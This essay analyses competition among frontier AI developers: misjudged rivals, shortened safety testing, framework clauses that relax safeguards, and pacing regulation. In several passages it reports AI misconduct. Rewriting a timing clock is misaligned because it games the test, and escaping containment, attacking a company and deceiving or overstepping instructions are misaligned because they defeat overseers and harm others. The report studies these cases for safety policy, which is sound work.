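Each developer knows how long it holds back its own models, but not how long its rivals hold back theirs. If it compares its best internal model with its rivals' released ones, it will overestimate its lead by the length of their delay. This could produce overplacement at every developer at once, even if all of them follow their rivals closely. Rumours can have the opposite effect, since a developer may hear about a rival's impressive result without hearing how far the model is from release.

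If a developer plans to use its lead for safety research, small errors in judging its rivals' progress matter a great deal. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a forum post (CA23, 2026), interprets Anthropic's conduct as a plan to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to pause for safety research. The post expects the lead to be less than a month. This is an outsider's interpretation, but if it is correct, misjudging a rival's progress by three or four weeks would determine whether Anthropic could pause at all.

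### Which error the record fits

Ignoring rivals is the form of competitor neglect that least fits frontier AI developers. The closest example is Google before ChatGPT, but Google misjudged which technology would matter at least as much as it misjudged who was working on it.

Developers seem to underrate rivals before a surprise and overrate them afterward. Google did not expect language models to advance so quickly, then feared for its search business. Meta forecast that it would lead the industry, then set up war rooms over DeepSeek. People who judge a rival by its latest release would make both errors, because they miss what the rival is working on and then treat one strong model as a lasting change.

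The pattern rests on only a few cases, which people remember because they were dramatic. Nobody keeps a list of the accurate but unremarkable things executives say about competitors, so we can't tell how often executives are wrong. Internal alarms are somewhat better evidence than public statements, but a chief executive may also declare an emergency to make staff work harder.

### What staff expect, and what nobody has asked them

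Surveys avoid some of these problems because the answers are usually anonymous. The largest recent one, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), covered Anthropic's staff. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey questioned 1,334 employees and 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Among the employees, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

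These answers measure optimism about the technology, not about Anthropic's rank. An employee who expects AI to make such a discovery could still expect Google's model to be the one that makes it. The survey is better evidence of how large a prize employees expect. When the researchers put people's answers into an economic model, the median employee's answers implied American economic growth of 17.1 per cent in 2030, compared with 5.4 per cent for the median member of the public. Someone who expects that much growth could think it worth entering even a very crowded race.

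No published survey appears to have asked staff at several frontier developers to rank their own companies. A useful one would go to the people who decide on spending and releases, because ordinary employees may have joined a company precisely because they expected it to win. An outside body would need to keep the answers secret and pay for accuracy. Four questions would separate most of the possible errors:

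| Question | Result that would reveal an error |
|---|---|
| What chance does each company have of leading Epoch AI's index in a year? | The chances that people give their own companies add up to well over 100 per cent (overplacement) |
| How many companies will then be within four months of the leader? | The guesses are too low (a blind spot) |
| When will a rival release a model as good as your best internal one? | The dates are too late (underrating rivals) or too early (overrating them) |
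| What chance will people at other companies give their own? | The guesses are far below the real answers (reference group neglect) |

A single total well above 100 per cent could be luck, because each company knows things about its own models that the others don't, and all of them might have had good news that month. Luck would not explain a total that stayed that high year after year.

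## Release timing and safety margins: the record

Frontier AI developers have sometimes cut their testing short to launch ahead of a rival. In the best-documented cases, the company was watching that rival closely, so competitor neglect does not explain the hurry. Developers have also delayed or restricted models to their own disadvantage. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model that had done badly in safety tests, even though Anthropic was a close competitor.

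### Launching before a rival does

The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard in November 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and had decided to release their own in about two weeks. They released ChatGPT that month. Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, but was holding it back to run more safety tests and to avoid starting a race. It released Claude 104 days after ChatGPT. OpenAI had noticed its rival but apparently expected it to launch earlier. The 104-day gap does not prove that OpenAI misjudged Anthropic's original plans, because ChatGPT's success may have changed them.

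Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". Within ten days, Bing's chatbot had produced messages threatening some users and telling a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. Its technology chief said that nobody could have discovered such problems in the laboratory, but that reasoning supports a small trial as much as a public launch.

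The clearest case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to The Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch before the conference and gave safety staff nine days for their tests. The Washington Post reported that the staff had one week, and quoted an insider who said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. Its safety report describes more than 100 outside testers, who had worked with earlier versions since March. The nine days therefore covered only the last tests for dangerous capabilities.

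### Six launches compared

The table covers five launches from 2023 to 2025 whose testing or safety report drew public criticism, plus GPT-4, which critics use as the standard of comparison. A safety report, often called a system card or model card, describes a developer's tests and their results. Choosing launches that drew criticism favours bad cases, so the table cannot show how common they are.

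| Launch | Date | Nearest major rival launch | Time for testing | Outside access | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot (Microsoft) | 7 February 2023 | Bard, a day earlier | Not published | Preview users from a waiting list | 35 days later, for the underlying GPT-4 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | Claude, same day | About six months | More than 50 experts | Same day |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | Google's conference, a day later | Seven to nine days for the last tests | More than 100 testers, on earlier versions | 87 days later |
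| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | OpenAI's image generator, same day | Not published | Not stated at launch | 22 days later |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a day later | Under a week for some testers | Three weeks for one group | Same day |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, two days later | Not published | Not stated at launch | 42 days later |

Each of these launches came within two days of a rival's. That was a striking coincidence in early 2023, when few companies had a chatbot to launch, but it meant very little by 2025. If nine rivals each release a notable model or feature once a month, at unrelated times, there is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one release will fall within two days of any given date. A launch can also coincide with a rival's and still follow months of testing, as GPT-4's did. The dates alone would not prove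 the case against OpenAI over GPT-4o, which rests on what insiders said about the executives' motive.

### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, linked the change to fears of a race towards powerful AI. The Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the work, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one called the change "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

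One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. If that is typical, testers with only a week would miss such capabilities unless they already knew what to look for.

OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. A former employee also objected that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of its models, and OpenAI replied that these were nearly identical to the final ones. Automation can explain some of the reduction, but not necessarily all of it, because it speeds up prepared tests while people still need time to think of new kinds of attack and try them.

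METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release. The Decoder reports that METR found the model cheating in about 1 to 2 per cent of its attempts, once by rewriting the clock that measured its speed. That was enough time to find a serious flaw, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report and published a short one 22 days later. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. But anyone could use the experimental version, so the label did not reduce the risk to the public. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025, saying that it was not a frontier model.

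xAI launched Grok 4 a day after an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for publishing no safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. It published results six weeks later.

A company that publishes its report late may still have done as much testing. Competition is a poor explanation for the delay, because a company that has finished its tests can write up the results in a few days. A delay of 42 days suggests that xAI's tests were incomplete or that it gave the report a low priority. OpenAI hurried GPT-4o because of a particular rival, but neither Google nor xAI is known to have done the same.

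### Clauses that depend on a rival's safeguards

Most frontier developers have published a safety framework that promises certain safeguards once their models reach a given level of danger. Several frameworks let the company relax those safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of 13 frameworks compared the company's models with those of rivals in this way, and that three of the six explicitly mention relaxing safeguards.

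| Framework | What a rival must have done | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Passed a danger threshold, or come close to passing it, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Developed or released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards against that danger | Confirm the facts, avoid adding meaningfully to overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
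| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Released a comparable model with weaker security | Adjust its recommended security level | None in the clause itself |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were less direct. Microsoft and Amazon assessed how much a model adds to the tools people already have. Meta's February 2025 framework counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies' models could each help someone build the same weapon, neither model is a critical risk, because the attacker could use the other.

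The clauses spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed such an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. By April 2025 the other five companies had added similar clauses, partly because many companies published their first frameworks in early 2025 to meet a deadline they had agreed with governments. But OpenAI already had a framework and added its clause the day before it released o3. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the same revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

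Some of these texts have since changed. By February 2026, Google DeepMind had dropped a line from February 2025 that made its adoption of safeguards depend on whether other companies adopted them too. That month, Anthropic rewrote its policy and gave up its promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready. According to Time, it now promised to delay only if it believed it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If two companies are level, each may think the other is ahead, in which case such a promise binds neither. A company that overestimates its rivals would also unintentionally release itself from the promise.

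OpenAI (2026) said in May that its 2025 framework remained the foundation of its approach, and in August that it would revise the framework. It has promised to announce any use of its clause, and did not invoke it in its two long posts that summer about the safety of its Astra model. The clauses show only what companies have reserved the right to do, not whether they have done it.

### How one exception becomes many

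The argument for a single exception is reasonable. Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help with an attack, and a rival has released an equally capable model with no safeguards. If 90 of them know about that model and can easily use it, a second company that drops its safeguards gives new help to at most ten people. The argument is weaker if attackers do not know which model is the least protected. If only 30 know, up to 70 could get new help. Williams and colleagues also note that two unprotected models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone.

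The argument fails altogether for harms that grow with the number of users. Suppose a safeguard prevents one serious accident, such as someone following dangerous medical advice, per million users each year. If a rival with 10 million users drops the safeguard, it causes ten accidents a year, and a company with 500 million users that then drops it too causes another 500. The risk of losing control of a model also adds up across companies.

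Several exceptions together can lower safeguards much further than one. Suppose four developers each block 90 per cent of dangerous requests, and then one of them, D, cuts its rate to 60 per cent. The other three have a clause like OpenAI's and stay five percentage points more protective than D, so they drop to 65 per cent. If everyone measures correctly, the rates fall no further.

But a company cannot see all of a competitor's safeguards, so it may think they are weaker than they are. Suppose each developer underestimates its rivals' safeguards by ten points:

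- A thinks D blocks 50 per cent, and drops to 55.
- B thinks A blocks 45 per cent, and drops to 50.
- C thinks B blocks 40 per cent, and drops to 45.
- D thinks C blocks 35 per cent, and drops to 40.

Each company believes it is more protective than the rival it is responding to, and the process can repeat. Safeguards fall at each step by the error minus the intended lead, which in this example is ten minus five. They stop falling only if companies aim for a lead at least as large as their error. OpenAI's clause does not say how large its lead would be.

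Small increases in risk can also compound even when every company measures them correctly. If six companies each make a change that they consider minor and that raises total risk by 10 per cent, total risk rises by 77 per cent.

A company that ignored its competitors would never use these clauses. They do harm when a company watches its rivals but misjudges them, for example by overestimating a rival's capabilities or by wrongly believing its own safeguards are better than the rival's. Anthropic's 2025 clause was especially vulnerable to the first error because it also covered a rival that was about to pass the threshold. Competitor neglect can occur later, when a company relaxes its safeguards without considering that this could trigger its rivals' clauses.

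### The delays of 2026

OpenAI slowed or stopped its work several times between July and October 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | Its AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| August | Slowed work on Astra and expanded its testing | Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities |
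| Announced 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on models meant for release | It needed better containment and monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned training run | It wanted more evidence that models would behave as intended |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
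| 28 September | Confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model was too deceptive and went beyond its instructions |

Once a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It later confirmed that Astra had, and began releasing the model in early September with its most advanced cyber abilities limited to selected testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into helping with a cyberattack, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The delay came with a measurable improvement, although about one attempt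 in 12 still got past the model's own refusals.

The extra safeguards also required substantial computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running it. With a fixed supply of computers, that leaves about 17 per cent less for the work being monitored. The number of days between a model's completion and its release does not reflect this reduction.

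OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence against the idea that competition always outweighs caution. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected it to be a major improvement at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI seems to have made the decision alone. Jackson (2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*) praised the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it.

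Still, OpenAI gave up less by cancelling its flagship than it might seem. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and it launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, during its September pause. By mid-November it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the cancellation probably delayed it by weeks. OpenAI also had less to lose from a delay because it lacked the computing power to serve all its customers. Demand for Astra was so high that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

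OpenAI had reasons for caution besides concern about the public. An unsafe release would have come soon after employees had resigned and the Hugging Face attack had harmed another company, and while former researchers were issuing warnings. These pressures may fade after a few months without an incident, so the pauses do not show how OpenAI would behave without them.

OpenAI was still paying attention to competitors when it delayed Astra, and it expected others to catch up. It had written in its April cybersecurity plan that advanced cyber abilities were unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival laboratories, although OpenAI had already paused twice on its own.

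The company has since made some of these steps routine. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Outside groups test the most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that developers should have to present a structured argument backed by evidence before continuing to train a frontier model with reinforcement learning. It calls rigorous versions of these arguments an aspiration, and the company still judges its own case. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, with oversight from a board committee.

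### Restricted models and removed skills

In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. By November it was selling the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, was available to everyone, while organisations working in those fields could apply for Mythos 5.2.

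By restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up sales of what was probably the best model in the world at the time. The net cost is hard to estimate because the restriction also attracted attention and large customers. Anthropic also had less to lose by waiting because no rival had released anything clearly as good.

The Chinese developer Moonshot had no such lead, but it still removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement for the sake of safety, and the new model was still far more capable of attacks than its predecessor. Moonshot then published the weights, which lets others train the missing skill back in.

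### Stronger models inside the companies

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources described a growing stock of powerful models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

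OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security, and also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Release dates are a limited measure of safety margins because developers can use models internally before releasing them. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, tests it until June and then releases it. The public had a five-month margin only if the model was locked away during that time. If the developer's own staff were using it to write code and run experiments, it could have escaped or sabotaged something at any point. The developer would also have lost little speed, since the model was already helping to build its successor. Companies can therefore delay a release for months while still racing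 very fast internally.

### More developers, faster releases, thinner margins

People who claim that crowding makes AI less safe usually argue that more developers lead to faster releases, and that faster releases lead to thinner safety margins.

The evidence that competition speeds up releases is circumstantial. Releases became more frequent as the number of developers grew after 2023, but developers also gained more computing power and AI tools that write much of their code in those years. Releases were especially frequent in September 2026, when two companies led the field, which suggests that one close rival may speed up releases more than several distant ones.

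The second step has better support, at least for OpenAI, where testing time fell from six months for GPT-4 to days for some testers of o3. More frequent releases explain part of that fall. A company that released a model every six weeks and tested each one for six months would always be releasing a model four generations old. Models released close together also tend to differ less, so each may need less testing. But several small improvements can add up to a dangerous ability that each round of testing was too short to find.

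A rival can also reduce a developer's safety margin directly, without a general increase in speed. Insiders' accounts document this for GPT-4o and make it likely for ChatGPT. It is only a guess that rivals also explain the late reports from Google and xAI.

A better test would compare safety margins with and without a close rival. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that in an endless race the front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is large. OpenAI's early record fits this. GPT-4 turned out to be about a year ahead of its rivals and had six months of testing, while GPT-4o had close competitors and a rushed final week. However, OpenAI could not have known the size of its lead while testing GPT-4, and GPT-4o was a smaller step up in ability. Astra had a long delay despite a close rival, which goes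 against the pattern. But it was also much more dangerous, and a fair comparison has to match models by how dangerous they are.

Surprise launches by rivals would provide the strongest evidence of whether competition shortens testing. Before each release, an outside body could record how many days of testing the developer planned, and afterwards how many it completed. Suppose developers always plan 40 days and normally complete an average of 38, but only 25 when a rival unexpectedly launches a strong model during the tests. The rival's launch would then have shortened testing by 13 days. Neither the model's danger nor better automation could explain the difference, because the plan was set before the rival's launch.

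Researchers could use the same records to tell these errors apart if the records included what executives believed about their rivals at the time. A company that neglects its competitors would probably finish its 40 days of testing whatever they do. One that judges them accurately might cut its tests only when a rival is actually close, and one that overestimates them would also cut them after a false rumour. Developers already have most of this information in their launch plans and internal messages. So far, outsiders have seen it mainly through leaks and lawsuits, which tend to reveal the worst cases.

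## Which remedies fit which error

Better information about rivals could keep some developers out of a contest they would probably lose, but it would not slow a developer that has good reason to hurry. Most proposals under discussion in late 2026 would therefore restrict developers' actions rather than correct their beliefs.

### Misjudged odds

A company that overrates its chances can take the outside view, ask independent reviewers to challenge its plan or measure itself against its rivals. The evidence that these steps change decisions is mixed. Kahneman's curriculum team carried on after learning how badly similar projects had gone. Forecasts are easier to change than decisions. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer reported in 2012 that private equity investors expected higher returns from a current deal than from comparable past ones, and that many lowered their forecasts after comparing them.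 In a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency, an hour's training, which included advice to start from comparable cases, made volunteers' forecasts 6 to 11 per cent more accurate. Neither study tested whether anybody abandoned a project.

The wrong feedback can make decisions worse. Students in Grieco and Hogarth's study changed their bets sharply after learning their own scores, even though those scores were weak evidence of their rank. An AI developer could likewise mistake improvement in its own results for a gain on its rivals. To guard against this, reviewers could write out each main rival's probable plan, including its likely response, before the board approves spending.

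Suppose reviewers corrected the odds in the earlier example, where ten developers each spend $50 billion to compete for a $300 billion prize and each gives itself a one-in-four chance. Those chances add up to 250 per cent, so the reviewers would divide each by 2.5 to get one in ten. The expected value of entering would fall from $75 billion to $30 billion, less than the $50 billion cost. But if all ten withdrew, nobody would compete for a prize that could support six entrants, and the developers could not tell from accurate odds which four should stay out. If the prize were $600 billion, entering would still be worth $60 billion after the correction, and all ten would enter.

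Correcting firms' beliefs would do even less to reduce haste. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, fully informed firms may still race, and in one version they may race even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### Ignorance of rivals' true position

A developer can test its rivals' released models, but not the ones they keep for internal use. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House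 task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Evaluators with this access would also learn how advanced the unreleased models are. Publishing that information could calm a developer that had overestimated its rivals, but it could also make a close race more dangerous by revealing that it is close.

Evaluators could instead publish only a reassurance, for example that no company expects to finish a much stronger model within 90 days. But if they did so every month and then stopped, everyone would know that some company was close. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid this problem, provided the regulator could act on them. Disclosure is most useful alongside a limit on pace, because it lets developers check that their rivals are complying.

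### Haste that is rational for each developer

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling on Washington to back international work on ways to control the speed of AI development. More than 1,300 people had signed it by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The signatories asked for the means to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, arguing that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

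In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

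Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which he said it might lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

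The length of the wait matters a great deal. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Suppose a new model takes 120 days to build without AI and 60 days with it. If a developer works unaided during the wait and at double speed afterwards, a 14-day wait lengthens the job from 60 days to 67, and a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it to between 90 and 105. The delay would be shorter in practice, because the developer could keep using the previous model.

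Anthropic's choice fits rational haste better than competitor neglect. Its chief executive recommends a much longer wait for everyone than the company adopted on its own, and a company that ignored its rivals would have no competitive reason for that difference.

Liability could also slow developers down. In Choi and colleagues' model, a single developer chooses the release date that is best for society if it pays for the same share of any harm as it receives of the benefits. For example, if a safe model earns its developer $10 billion and gives customers another $30 billion in value, the developer should pay a quarter of the damage from an unsafe one.

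Competition can still cause a rush at that level of liability. In the earlier example of two firms whose models share the same flaws, releasing an unsafe model costs 1 and both firms release early. Raising that cost to just over 1.3 would make each firm prefer to wait, whatever its rival did. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Choi and colleagues also think policymakers may have little power over first-mover advantages and the fear of missing out, which they consider a reason for direct regulation.

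As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for such regulation, and none was law.

| Proposal | Status | Who would test models | Main limits on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan's revision of a bipartisan bill from July | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
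| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on growth in capabilities |

Hashim and colleagues report that all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, and the first bill to address pace directly. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and the government could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Violations would bring civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

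The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not do so for 18 months. A developer that finished a new model every 90 days would build six in that time. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Too many developers

If business stealing brings in too many developers, correcting their beliefs will not help, but charging them to enter could. In the earlier example, where seven firms enter and three would be best, the third firm gains $30 billion by entering and the fourth gains $15.6 billion. A licence fee of $20 billion would therefore stop entry at three. Nobody knows enough about the demand for AI to set such a fee accurately, and a fee keeps out careful developers as readily as careless ones. The MONITOR Act would license models,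 which is different from limiting the number of companies.

Mergers directly reduce the number of competing developers. The hiring deals of 2024 also removed companies from the field, but those companies' researchers went on to work for competitors. A full merger would end the rivalry between two companies and might give the combined company a large enough lead to spend more time on safety.

OpenAI's 2018 charter offered another way to reduce the number of competitors. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI is not known to have acted on the promise, and it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by it.

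The promise works only if one developer is clearly ahead. If two developers each have a 45 per cent chance of building AGI first, neither reaches the threshold and both keep racing. Overplacement weakens the promise further, because a company that gives itself a 60 per cent chance can give its rival at most 40 per cent. A company that believes it is the only careful developer could also decide that no rival qualifies, however far ahead.

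### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Critics of intervention warn that it could mainly protect established companies and their profits. If a rule costs $100 million a year to follow, a developer with sales of $50 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while one with sales of $100 million would spend all of its revenue.

The companies' own proposals have added to the suspicion. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance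 of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a similar objection to OpenAI's proposed framework, finding that it specified how federal law would override state law far more fully than how to measure a model's danger.

In a September letter published by ARI (2026), after a summer of AI incidents, advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Overriding state law has also lost support. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would have overridden state law, but none of the three later proposals would override stronger state laws. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei now agrees that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued.

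Lawmakers can also reduce the burden on small companies. The original FRONTIER Act set different requirements for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This protects entrants, but a small company can build a dangerous model, so an exemption based only on size could exempt dangerous models. A speed limit, by contrast, mainly restrains the leaders. If they had to wait before using their strongest models for research, followers would have more time to catch up.

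### When restraint needs an agreement

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. A court could likewise reject a safety defence of an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models. Companies could also use safety as an excuse to keep new products off the market and prices high.

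In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. Amodei had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Developers can lawfully slow down on their own, lobby together for a speed limit and obey one that Congress imposes. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against competition claims when they follow certain government-approved voluntary agreements. Sharing accident reports carries less legal risk than agreeing on release dates, but it does less to slow a race.

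### Concentrated power and foreign rivals

Having fewer developers could make a race safer, but it could also give the remaining companies more power over prices, research and public life. It would also leave fewer independent approaches to fall back on if the leading one proved unsafe. These objections are strong against mergers and expensive licences but weaker against a speed limit, which can apply to any number of developers. Under a licensing system, officials could also use their power over releases to favour companies they liked.

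American rules might also slow American developers without slowing Chinese ones. If each generation took 30 to 45 days longer, as in the example above, a lead of 64 days, the lag Raschka measured for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, would disappear within two or three generations. A lead of seven months, Epoch AI's average for Chinese models, would last about five to seven generations.

Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and can restrain China in other ways, such as limiting chip exports. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so a slowdown in the United States might slow them too. An agreement would still be needed if Chinese developers caught up. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not limit how fast either country's developers move.
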